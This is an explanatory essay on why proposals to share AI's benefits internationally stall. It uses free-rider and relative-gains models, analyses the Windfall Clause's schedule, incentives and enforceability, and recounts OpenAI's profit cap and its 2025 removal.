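# Why proposals to share the benefits of AI stall, and what earlier sharing schemes show

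## What AI benefit sharing asks of companies and governments

AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI across countries. A handful of firms, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and without intervention much of the money and many of the useful applications may stay where those firms are. Both OpenAI and China's government have endorsed sharing the benefits. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" first among its principles, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes "shared benefits" among its basic principles. In July 2026 all 193 UN member states met companies and researchers in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

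Few of these endorsements commit the endorser to giving anything. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, found no existing initiative large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme. It also supplies the usual definition of benefit sharing, "efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal ...". Because the definition covers only efforts to widen access, a Kenyan firm that buys a chatbot subscription at the ordinary price helps AI spread but isn't an example of sharing. If markets spread AI quickly enough by themselves, sharing schemes are redundant. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more demandingly, as fair distribution under conditions of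 safety. The looser definition is more useful for asking why schemes stall, since it doesn't require agreement on what is fair.

People who call for benefit sharing want different things from it. Some want economic growth in poorer countries, where nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and where AI that replaces labour could erode the advantage of low wages. Others want what Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs, without undue outside control. The third motive is geopolitical and belongs mostly to the frontier AI states, the countries that host the most advanced developers. They can trade AI for diplomatic support, for new markets, or for a partner's signature on safety rules, a use that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also proposes. These motives can conflict.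 For example, the US government may count it as a success if another country comes to run its hospitals and tax office on American models, even though that country would have lost self-determination.

### Who bears the cost

Dennis and colleagues group the proposals by whether they share the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns.

Sharing resources means sharing data, skilled engineers, knowledge of training methods and above all compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Governments could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries, or pool machines much as several states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN. Taxpayers or philanthropists would pay for the computing. Leading developers would also lose out, though less visibly, because advanced chips are scarce and they could not use any that went into a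 subsidised pool. Training GPT-4 took an estimated $78 million of compute, and one forecast put the cost of a single training run at up to $1 billion by 2027, so developers have a lasting reason to keep the compute they have.

Access means letting people use the systems through an app, through an API (an interface by which other software calls a model) or by downloading the model itself. Unless a government subsidises access, the developer bears the lost revenue and the running cost of every answer. At the start of 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Netflix and Microsoft charge less in poorer markets because this is profitable for them. No leading AI developer did so at that time. Some were reportedly already losing money, and customers in rich countries could have disguised their location to get the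 lower price. Governments had not made up the difference either. The US export bank authorised nearly $8 million of finance for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, which is very little compared with the cost of one training run.

Money comes from shareholders if companies give away profits, and from taxpayers if governments raise their aid budgets. Proposals range from the Windfall Clause, a pledge by companies to give away extreme profits, to a global fund like the one the UN has proposed. Recipients may well prefer cash because they can spend it on anything. But it is the form of sharing that leaves payers most open to challenge, since company directors owe duties to shareholders and ministers have to defend the transfer to voters. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

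Dennis and colleagues argue that benefit sharing may be intractable, for three reasons. First, a serious scheme may need several actors to take costly action, with governments transferring resources or cooperating with other states, and companies paying more tax, donating profits or cutting prices. Second, these actions often go against each actor's own incentives. Third, international promises usually lack anything like a domestic court to enforce them. The need for several actors is an even greater obstacle because the inputs only work together. Chips are of little use to a country without engineers, and free model access does little for the third of the world's population that lacks reliable internet.

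This argument is tentative because it rests on reasoning about incentives, backed mainly by the record of foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues themselves think that some steps, such as paying for digital infrastructure, serve donors' interests well enough to start at once. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) also make a substantial moral case in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, with five separate arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. But they leave open how to deliver those benefits while keeping the incentive to innovate, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that global justice "barely influences decision-making" on benefit sharing.

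### What sharing uses up

How much the giver gives up by sharing depends partly on what is shared. Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous (one person's use leaves less for others) and excludable (the supplier can keep people out at reasonable cost). *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a UN University study, sets out the combinations and stresses that both properties come in degrees. A public good, such as street lighting or knowledge, is neither rivalrous nor excludable. A club good, such as a streaming service, serves many people at once but can shut out those who don't pay. Private goods, such as food and clothing, are both rivalrous and excludable.

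A published training method is a public good. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is very nearly one too, because downloads don't use it up and the developer cannot recall it. A model that people can reach only through an API is closer to a club good, because the developer can refuse whole countries. In January 2025, OpenAI did not serve China, Russia or Iran. Such a model is not purely a club good, because each answer takes up some chip time. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) therefore uses developers' limits on API requests as one gauge of how rivalrous a language model is, meaning how far one person's use leaves less for others. Chips, money and an engineer's working year are private goods, because giving them to one country leaves less for others.

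Benefit sharing can hurt a company even when what it shares costs nothing to copy, because the company may lose its advantage over competitors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. If other surgeons had copied the design, the family would have lost its edge in the trade. Volvo faced the same choice in 1959 with the three-point seat belt and opened the patent to everyone. Like the Chamberlens, AI developers have an incentive not to share. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that executives hold much of their pay in company shares, so their own wealth depends on capturing the value of what they build.

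The other problem is that a free model may be useless to someone who has nothing to run it on. Stinckwich and colleagues make this point about openly licensed AI in general, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the widest gap between promise and reality in compute. Releasing free models is therefore a cheap and real form of sharing, but it is incomplete, and the missing parts are largely private goods that somebody has to buy.

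### Five donors and a fund

Suppose that the donors would gain from buying them. They still might not pay.

Suppose five rich countries each have $10 billion they could give to a fund that brings AI to poorer countries. The five would benefit too, because recipients would agree to safety rules, fewer cyberattacks would cross borders, and trade would grow. If every $10 billion paid in brought each of the five $4 billion in benefits, whoever paid it, one such payment would yield $20 billion for the group but only $4 billion for the country that made it.

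If all five pay, each receives 5 × 4 = 20 for its 10 and ends up 10 ahead. If nobody pays, each ends up with 0. All five prefer the first outcome. Now look at the choice from inside one donor's finance ministry:

| Other donors who pay | Net result if this donor pays | Net result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

In every row, the donor is better off by 6 if it keeps its money, because paying costs 10 and brings back 4. All five ministries can work this out, so they all hold back, and each ends up 10 worse off than if all had paid. Enjoying a shared return while others carry the cost is called free riding. The incentive to free ride arises whenever a payment costs more than it returns to the payer (here, 10 against 4) but less than it returns to the group (20).

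On the same numbers, a payer that privately captured a return of 12, for instance through contracts for its own data-centre firms, would pay without any prompting. That may be one reason why a frontier state would favour direct deals with chosen partners over a common fund, because the state that pays for a direct deal gains the partner's loyalty and customers for its firms.

Or the donors could agree that the fund opens only if all five contribute. Each would then net 10 by contributing and 0 by refusing, so each contributes. But if one donor drops out, the other four would still net 6 each by going ahead without it (4 × 4 − 10). A cynical fifth donor can guess that they will waive the rule, refuse to contribute, and still receive 16. The example leaves out that real donors meet year after year and can punish a partner who cheats, so real cooperation is less hopeless than in the table.

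### When the rival gains more

Each donor in the example considers only its own result. Governments often consider a rival's result too, which international-relations scholars call a concern with relative gains.

Go back to the row where four donors pay and one holds back. The payers net 6 each and the free rider nets 16. If the free rider is a friendly country, the payers may grumble and still prefer 6 to having no fund. If it is a payer's chief rival, that payer has just fallen 10 behind. One simple way to write down how the payer sees it is

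V = g − k(r − g)

where g is its own gain, r is the rival's gain, and k measures how much it minds being behind. With g = 6 and r = 16, V = 6 − 10k. A donor that doesn't care about the gap (k = 0) values the deal at 6. At k = 0.6 the deal is worth nothing to it, and at k = 1 the value is −4. In money it is still 6 richer than with no fund at all, but it judges itself worse off and votes against. Free riding is not even necessary for this. If the rival pays its full share but uses the fund's results better, netting 25 against the donor's 10, then V = 10 − 15k, and any k above two-thirds turns the gain into a loss.

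Nobody has measured k for the United States or China, but there are good reasons to think that AI raises it. The same systems have civilian and military uses. In the podcast *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024), Manning said that countries with a technological lead have a strong interest in preserving it against their rivals, so schemes to distribute chips or models conflict with other incentives. The US has acted on this interest through export controls on advanced chips.

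*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Aid money or a narrow medical model would normally count as benefit-sharing, and unmonitored use of the most capable American system as power-sharing. Justen acknowledges that the line is fuzzy, since enough money given irrevocably also becomes power. A rival might not give up anything large, such as its own advanced AI programme, in return for benefits alone. It might need a share of power, which the giver is most reluctant to part with because of concerns about relative gains.

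### Promises that others can believe

A deal can make sense for everyone and still fail because one side doubts that the other will keep it. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would hurt whoever made it. Poorer countries have reason to doubt such promises, given the record of past aid. A country that plans its public services around promised AI and then loses it may be more vulnerable than if nobody had promised anything. The giver, in turn, worries that its partner will take the benefits and drop the safety rules.

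Justen lists familiar remedies. A state can build up a record of smaller promises kept, ratify a treaty, let inspectors in, place something valuable in escrow that it forfeits if it cheats, or proceed in small steps that each side can reverse. Most of these work by making a state lose something if it breaks its promise. Justen also raises a speculative case in which they stop working. If advanced AI made the leading state so rich and secure that sanctions no longer hurt, it could break any promise and lose little, and other states that merely suspected this might refuse deals they would otherwise want. This is a reason to bind the future winners early, before they know how much they stand to give up, and the Windfall Clause relies on the same reasoning.

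The form in which AI is shared matters as much as the written agreement. A provider can switch off API access at any moment, which lets it cut off a customer who misuses the system but also gives it a way to coerce the recipient. If it shares downloadable weights instead, it cannot take them back, so the recipient does not have to rely on the provider's promises, but the provider can no longer control how the recipient uses them. I know of no form of AI sharing that fully satisfies both sides on this point.

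### Five questions for any scheme

The obstacles above reduce to five questions, which apply equally to a vaccine pool or a seabed treaty.

1. Who would pay? "The international community" has no bank account. Shareholders, taxpayers and customers do, and they resist in different ways.
2. When would they pay? A promise about profits that don't yet exist is cheap to make, and it grows dearer to keep as the profits arrive.
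3. What would the payer get back? It matters whether the return goes to the payer alone or to every donor, since only the shared kind invites free riding.
4. What did the payer fear to lose? The answer may be money, but it may also be a lead over a rival or control of a dangerous technology, and a discount does nothing for those fears.
5. Who could enforce the deal? Sometimes a court or a treaty body can. Sometimes the only sanction is that the other side stops cooperating, which works for as long as its cooperation is worth something.

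## The Windfall Clause: a pledge to give away extreme profits

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises, long before it is rich, to donate part of any profit large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. The forum encyclopaedia entry *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) works it out in detail. Shareholders would pay only in years of extreme profit, and an outside body, the "distributor", would spend the money for the benefit of people everywhere.

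Governments could tax such profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues would welcome a tax that met the same goals. But they worry that a national tax mostly helps the citizens of the country that collects it. If the winning company is based in California, a farmer in Malawi gets little from a higher American corporate tax. They leave open how a distributor should divide the money, for example whether to give an equal share to every country or to every person.

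### The schedule and one year's payment

O'Keefe and colleagues offer a schedule as an illustration. It works like income tax bands, but with the bands set as shares of world output. The middle column below converts them into dollars, assuming world output of $120 trillion a year, close to its present level.

| Annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Donation from profit within the band |
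|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that made $2 trillion in profit in one year would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the remaining $800 billion ($160 billion). The total would be $170.8 billion, or about 8.5% of its profit.

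A company with $500 billion in profit would owe only $3.8 billion, less than 1%. So a company could become far richer than any technology company of 2020 and still give away very little. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% band.

The 1% band raises little money, but it has a legal purpose. A company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding. These payments also give the distributor practice before the sums become enormous. Because the higher rates apply only to profit within each band, a company always keeps more by earning more.

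### Why a firm might sign

The first attraction is that the promise costs little when the firm makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It would then owe about $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance that nothing happens, they put the cost at about $650 million in today's terms, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the usual method, gives about $1.1 billion.)

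That figure depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of a windfall and on its date. By the same method, a 10% chance of a windfall ten years away puts the cost of the pledge at about $170 billion. The more likely a company is to earn a windfall, the more the pledge costs it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and write that a company's willingness to sign should count as evidence against its expecting a windfall soon. They treat the project as urgent for that reason.

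The next reason is reputation, since customers and the public may think better of a company that has promised to share. But a company can get much of this goodwill from a non-binding promise. In 2026 Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, xAI and OpenAI signed a pledge at the White House to cover the electricity costs of their own data centres. The pledge had no legal force, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*. Unless the public can tell binding promises from non-binding ones, a company seeking goodwill has little reason to bind itself.

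Supporters also hope the clause would attract staff who care about how their employer behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. I wouldn't rely on that number, because the firms differ in many other ways. Employees at AI companies also often hold shares, so the clause would reduce their own pay if the company made the extreme profits they hope for.

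O'Keefe and colleagues also expect signing to lower the risk that governments tax or seize a very profitable company. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, is a partial precedent. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare because it was worried about criticism and nationalisation. The governor refused the cheque because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Signing the clause would not guarantee protection, since a private contract cannot stop a parliament from taxing the same profits.

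Finally, a firm might sign to protect itself against losing. If a rival wins the whole market, the losers' shareholders could be left with nothing, so competitors might agree in advance that whoever wins will compensate the rest. A commenter suggested this in *FHI Report*, a forum discussion of the proposal, and O'Keefe replied that such an agreement might break antitrust law. The ordinary clause gives much less protection, because the money goes to good causes and a losing firm's shareholders benefit only as members of the public.

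### Would investors leave?

The most serious commercial objection is that investors would prefer companies that have not signed. When two firms with equal prospects are raising money and one has pledged to give away part of any extreme profits, investors will pay less for that firm's shares. If the more responsible firms are the ones that sign, the clause makes it less likely that a responsible firm wins.

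O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They reply that the company could give the distributor shares instead of cash, and then sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on any windfall.

A commenter in the forum discussion who had spent five years as an equity analyst disputed this reply, arguing that paying in shares changes little because a company can sell shares to raise cash, or use cash to buy shares back. A prior claim matters mainly in bankruptcy, when the company would owe nothing under the clause anyway. Exempting new shares would satisfy investors, but the pledge would shrink as the company issued more of them. A firm with 80 shares that sold 10 exempt ones would cut its top rate from 50% to 44.4%, and after enough funding rounds the clause might cover only 1% of the company.

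O'Keefe then suggested instead creating a special class of shares at signing and placing them in a trust. The shares would be worth almost nothing at that time because every other shareholder gets paid first. The distributor would at least own something from the start. But this doesn't answer the analyst's underlying point that a share is worth the future payments its owner expects, and that the clause reduces those payments however it is structured.

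If a third of a company's value rests on outcomes in which it earns 2% of world output, signing the clause would lower its value by 3% or 4%. This is because the company would give away about a tenth of its profit in those outcomes under the illustrative schedule. That would put it at a disadvantage in raising money, but probably not a fatal one. The clause would reduce returns on new investment more once the company is rich. A project that returns 20% before tax returns 15% after a 25% tax, 11% if the company also donates a fifth of the profit, and 5% at the top donation rate of one half. O'Keefe conceded in the discussion that the clause would discourage some innovation.

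Investors would have nowhere to go if every serious competitor signed, but each competitor would rather that the others signed first.

### A model of the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, avoid this problem with the all-or-nothing rule from the donor example, under which the clause binds no firm until every competitor has signed. They then ask whether each firm would be better off if all signed than if none did.

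They build on an earlier model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several firms compete to build a transformative AI system first. Each has a capability, which is its speed if it takes no precautions, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. If not, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a firm minds a rival's victory. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

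Suppose that all the firms know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and that *e* = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake by dropping to just under 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.3. Staying behind would give it half of 0.5, or 0.25, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up's expected payoff is 0.2 either way. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, the highest level at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. That level is the lead divided by *e*, and it leaves a 60% risk of disaster.

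A Windfall Clause makes losing less painful, because the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value to some degree. The runner-up then has less reason to cut corners, and the leader can afford more caution. Two more quantities enter the model: *τ*, the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and *d*, how much firms dislike the donations on the same scale as *e*. The leader's safety level becomes

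s = lead ÷ [e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)], up to a maximum of 1.

With *d* = 0.3, the race above comes out like this:

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The leader doubles its expected payoff by pledging to give away two-thirds of the prize, because a smaller prize that it will certainly receive is worth more than a larger one with a 60% chance of catastrophe. Pledging more than 68% only lowers its payoff, since the race is already safe.

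Whether firms join depends mostly on how much they dislike the donations. When they already know who is ahead, some clause benefits everyone as long as *d* is no more than 1 ÷ (1 + s), or about 0.71 here, where s is the safety level without a clause. The limit is lower if they sign before anyone knows who is ahead. In the standard case of Bova and colleagues, with two firms and moderate enmity, firms will pledge the whole prize only if *d* is at most about 0.4. More competitors, a closer race or more hostility usually raise the limit, so firms have most to gain from signing when the race is most dangerous. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already maintain full safety, which gains nothing from a clause and would prefer not to have one.

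There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the pledge may be too small to matter much. O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule takes about a tenth of profit when profit reaches 2% of world output, and in the table a 10% pledge raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. A clause strong enough to make the race much safer would have to take several times as much, and investors would be much harder to persuade. Second, firms in the model cannot earn a windfall without risking disaster. If a company can get extremely rich from perfectly safe products, the clause reduces its profit without improving safety.

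The promise also has to be believable. Bova and colleagues find that, before the race ends, firms which signed early would rarely want to leave once they learned their positions, although the leader might want to bargain the pledge down. They do not model the harder part, which is whether the winner actually pays, so the results in the table depend on someone being able to make it pay. A leader that has won safely under the 68% pledge has a payoff of 0.80 if it pays and 1.00 if it keeps everything. If the runner-up expects it to keep everything, the runner-up will race as though nobody had signed, and the safety level will fall back to 0.40.

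### Could anyone enforce it?

Directors owe duties to shareholders, so O'Keefe and colleagues first had to show that a board may sign the clause. They focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' business decisions but expect charitable gifts to be reasonable. For guidance, they look to the tax rules, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. Gifts under a triggered clause could easily exceed that limit.

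*The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. It compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them before tax. A salary that large would have been absurd for Facebook in 2005, but the grant was probably reasonable when the board made it. The paper adds that no American court has struck down a corporate gift in the handful of modern challenges, and that a court would hesitate to cancel a contract on which an innocent charity relied.

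I find this persuasive for a company with a remote chance of a windfall. It is weaker for a company whose investors already expect enormous profits, because the expected cost of the pledge is then large even at signing. The legal defence therefore weakens as a windfall becomes more likely.

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a forum post by a law student, concludes that under English law directors could sign the clause safely, but the distributor would lack a good remedy if the company broke its word. Once a company has declared a $2 trillion profit, anyone can calculate what it owes. But a company could sell its most promising technology for $100 billion to a buyer that never signed, before anyone knows what the technology is worth. Its profit from the sale would fall below the first threshold, so it would owe nothing. The distributor could sue, but English courts don't compensate losses that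 they consider too speculative, and they generally won't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors would be foolish to accept less than the technology's full value in such a sale, and that the clause would apply to the price. This reasoning holds if both sides know the value, but it is weak in the years before a breakthrough, when the price reflects a small chance of success. The law student recommends writing specific prohibitions into the contract, such as a ban on any transfer without first notifying the distributor, but warns that English courts tend to read general duties of good faith narrowly.

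Signing is supposed to earn a company goodwill, but competition law may discourage it from publicising its signature. If many AI companies signed and publicly urged others to follow, a British regulator could conceivably treat this as coordination between competitors, void the contracts and fine the companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The law student thinks this unlikely, but still advises companies not to publicise their signatures loudly, which would lose them much of the goodwill.

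The underlying problem is that a winner may be too powerful to punish, a difficulty Justen also raised about states. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company in the 20% band might outspend, manipulate or ignore whoever tried to collect. They suggest giving the distributor an ownership stake, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help against a company that still obeyed the courts.

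### Who has signed

No major AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. Web searches found no signatories or comparable company pledges up to November 2026. A company could have signed in private, but it would have given up the public credit that O'Keefe and colleagues give as a main reason to sign.

This absence comes despite the companies' stated aims. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each describing the benefit of humanity as its mission or duty. OpenAI did adopt a cap on its investors' returns, a related measure discussed in the next section.

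The closest thing to a Windfall Clause in 2026 came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake would be worth up to about $50 billion. A company of that size would owe nothing under the clause's illustrative schedule until its annual profit passed $120 billion.

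In that respect Anthropic's plan is more generous than the clause, and it avoids the long wait for a windfall. But the fund would stay at 5% of the shares unless the company chose to add more, whereas the clause takes a larger fraction of profits as they grow. The fund would also be held inside the company, and Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund or who would benefit. Under the clause, an outside distributor would have a contract and could sue to enforce it.

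## OpenAI's profit cap and its removal

In 2019 OpenAI adopted something close to a Windfall Clause by limiting what its investors could earn and assigning everything above the limit to a charity. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to pass on profits above a set level. OpenAI removed the limit in October 2025.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. Fortune (2026) reviewed its filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The 2018 charter was vaguer: it dropped the word "evenly" and specified no amount, date or recipient. Under the heading "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use its influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and accepted a primary duty to humanity.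 It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Donations could not pay for the computing OpenAI needed. It had raised $137 million in cash, but in 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion (OpenAI, 2024).

### How the cap worked

OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit. Investors and staff could own part of it and earn returns up to a cap, which OpenAI negotiated with each investor in advance. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round, OpenAI (2019) set the cap at 100 times the money invested, and it expected to offer lower multiples later.

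An investor who put in $10 million in that first round could therefore receive at most $1 billion:

| What the stake would have paid without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The Windfall Clause takes a rising share of profits, whereas OpenAI's cap took nothing until the stake had returned 100 times its cost, and then took all further returns.

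The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors agreed in writing that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and board members who held a stake could not vote on payouts where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI also wrote that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes", so the promise depended on the board's willingness to keep it.

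### What a cap costs a company that needs capital

OpenAI's first round raised just over $100 million, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion. In 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in what Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history, and it still needed more. Fortune reported that the cap and the unusual structure may have kept some potential investors away.

In a 2025 letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, OpenAI said more bluntly that many investors had turned it down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. OpenAI had an incentive to stress this because it was asking a regulator to accept the change. But Reuters had already reported in 2024 that OpenAI had promised investors it would remove the cap within two years, according to ITPro's *OpenAI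 is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*.

Even a cap of 100 times the investment can put investors off, because much of the expected payout may come from a small chance of a much larger return. Suppose that the investor with $10 million sees a 90% chance of losing everything, a 9% chance of making 50 times the stake and a 1% chance of making 1,000 times. Without a cap, the expected payout is $145 million, and $100 million of that comes from the 1% chance. With the cap, the extreme outcome pays $1 billion instead of $10 billion. This cuts the expected payout by over 60%, to $55 million, even though the cap has only a 1% chance of applying.

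For someone investing in late 2025, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, a return of 100 times would have required a company worth $50 trillion, more than 40% of a year's world output. Accepting that cap would have cost a new investor almost nothing, and the public would have gained almost nothing from it. A cap of five times would have taken effect at $2.5 trillion and given the public a real claim on returns above that level. But investors hoping for larger returns could buy uncapped shares in a competitor. Neither Google nor Meta had a cap, and by OpenAI's account they planned to spend $75 billion and up to $65 billion respectively on AI in 2025.

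OpenAI's need for capital also weakened the nonprofit's claim, since investors had to reach their caps first. If OpenAI had raised the $10 billion it estimated in 2019, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, investors could have taken $1 trillion before the nonprofit received any excess. If it raised $300 billion with a cap of five times, they could take another $1.5 trillion.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a different reason in a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published in May. He argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. This is a good argument about fundraising, because a sole leader can dictate terms to investors, but a weaker one about profits. If competition keeps profits ordinary, returns never reach the cap and investors lose nothing. If investors object anyway, they presumably still think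 extreme profits are possible, which is the case the cap was designed for.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it got

OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have done much more than remove the cap. It would have given sole control of the business to a new public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have held shares and done charitable work.

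Former employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups opposed this in an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). They warned that lifting the cap might transfer enormous wealth from humanity to shareholders. But they mainly defended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which they thought would serve the nonprofit's purpose better than any sum of money. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still removed the cap.

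Under the final deal, set out in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also got a warrant, which gives it extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI gained ordinary shares that it could sell to anyone. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) presented the deal as a gain for the charity as well, because it gave the foundation a route to major resources before AGI arrived, without waiting for investors to reach their profit caps.

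Whether the swap was fair depends on how big OpenAI becomes. Under the cap the nonprofit was entitled to everything above a very high line, and it now owns about a quarter of the whole. Suppose that the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion, as in the $10 billion example:

| Total value paid to owners | Nonprofit's excess under the cap | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $130 billion |
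| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two deals are worth the same to the foundation when the total equals the caps divided by 0.74. The foundation does better under the new deal if the total is lower than that, and increasingly worse as the total rises above it. The table is slightly too favorable to the new deal, because the nonprofit also held a capped stake of its own under the old one and because selling new shares will shrink the 26%. The warrant would make the new deal worth more than the table shows, but only in very good outcomes.

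The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits and ended up with 26% of the company. The complaint is fair if one expects OpenAI to be worth many trillions, but anyone who thinks the company would have run out of money under the cap will see 26% of a funded company as the better asset.

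### Who could hold OpenAI to its promise

A promise to humanity can be enforced only if someone can go to court on humanity's behalf. For a Delaware nonprofit, that is the state's attorney general. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings's office said the beneficiaries she represented were "all of humanity".

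Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California had real leverage, and they used it mainly on control and safety. The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors. When they decide safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission, and a foundation committee can stop the release of a model. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also promised to give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission, and agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes.

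The financial question was whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit, and Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to help answer it. Neither state's conditions include a minimum yearly payout or any share for people abroad.

State officials answer to voters at home. California's agreement records OpenAI's commitment to create jobs in the state, keeps its headquarters there, and describes the charity's assets as benefiting "the People of California". Senator Chris Coons welcomed a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). Although humanity was the legal beneficiary, no one in the negotiations had been elected by people outside the United States.

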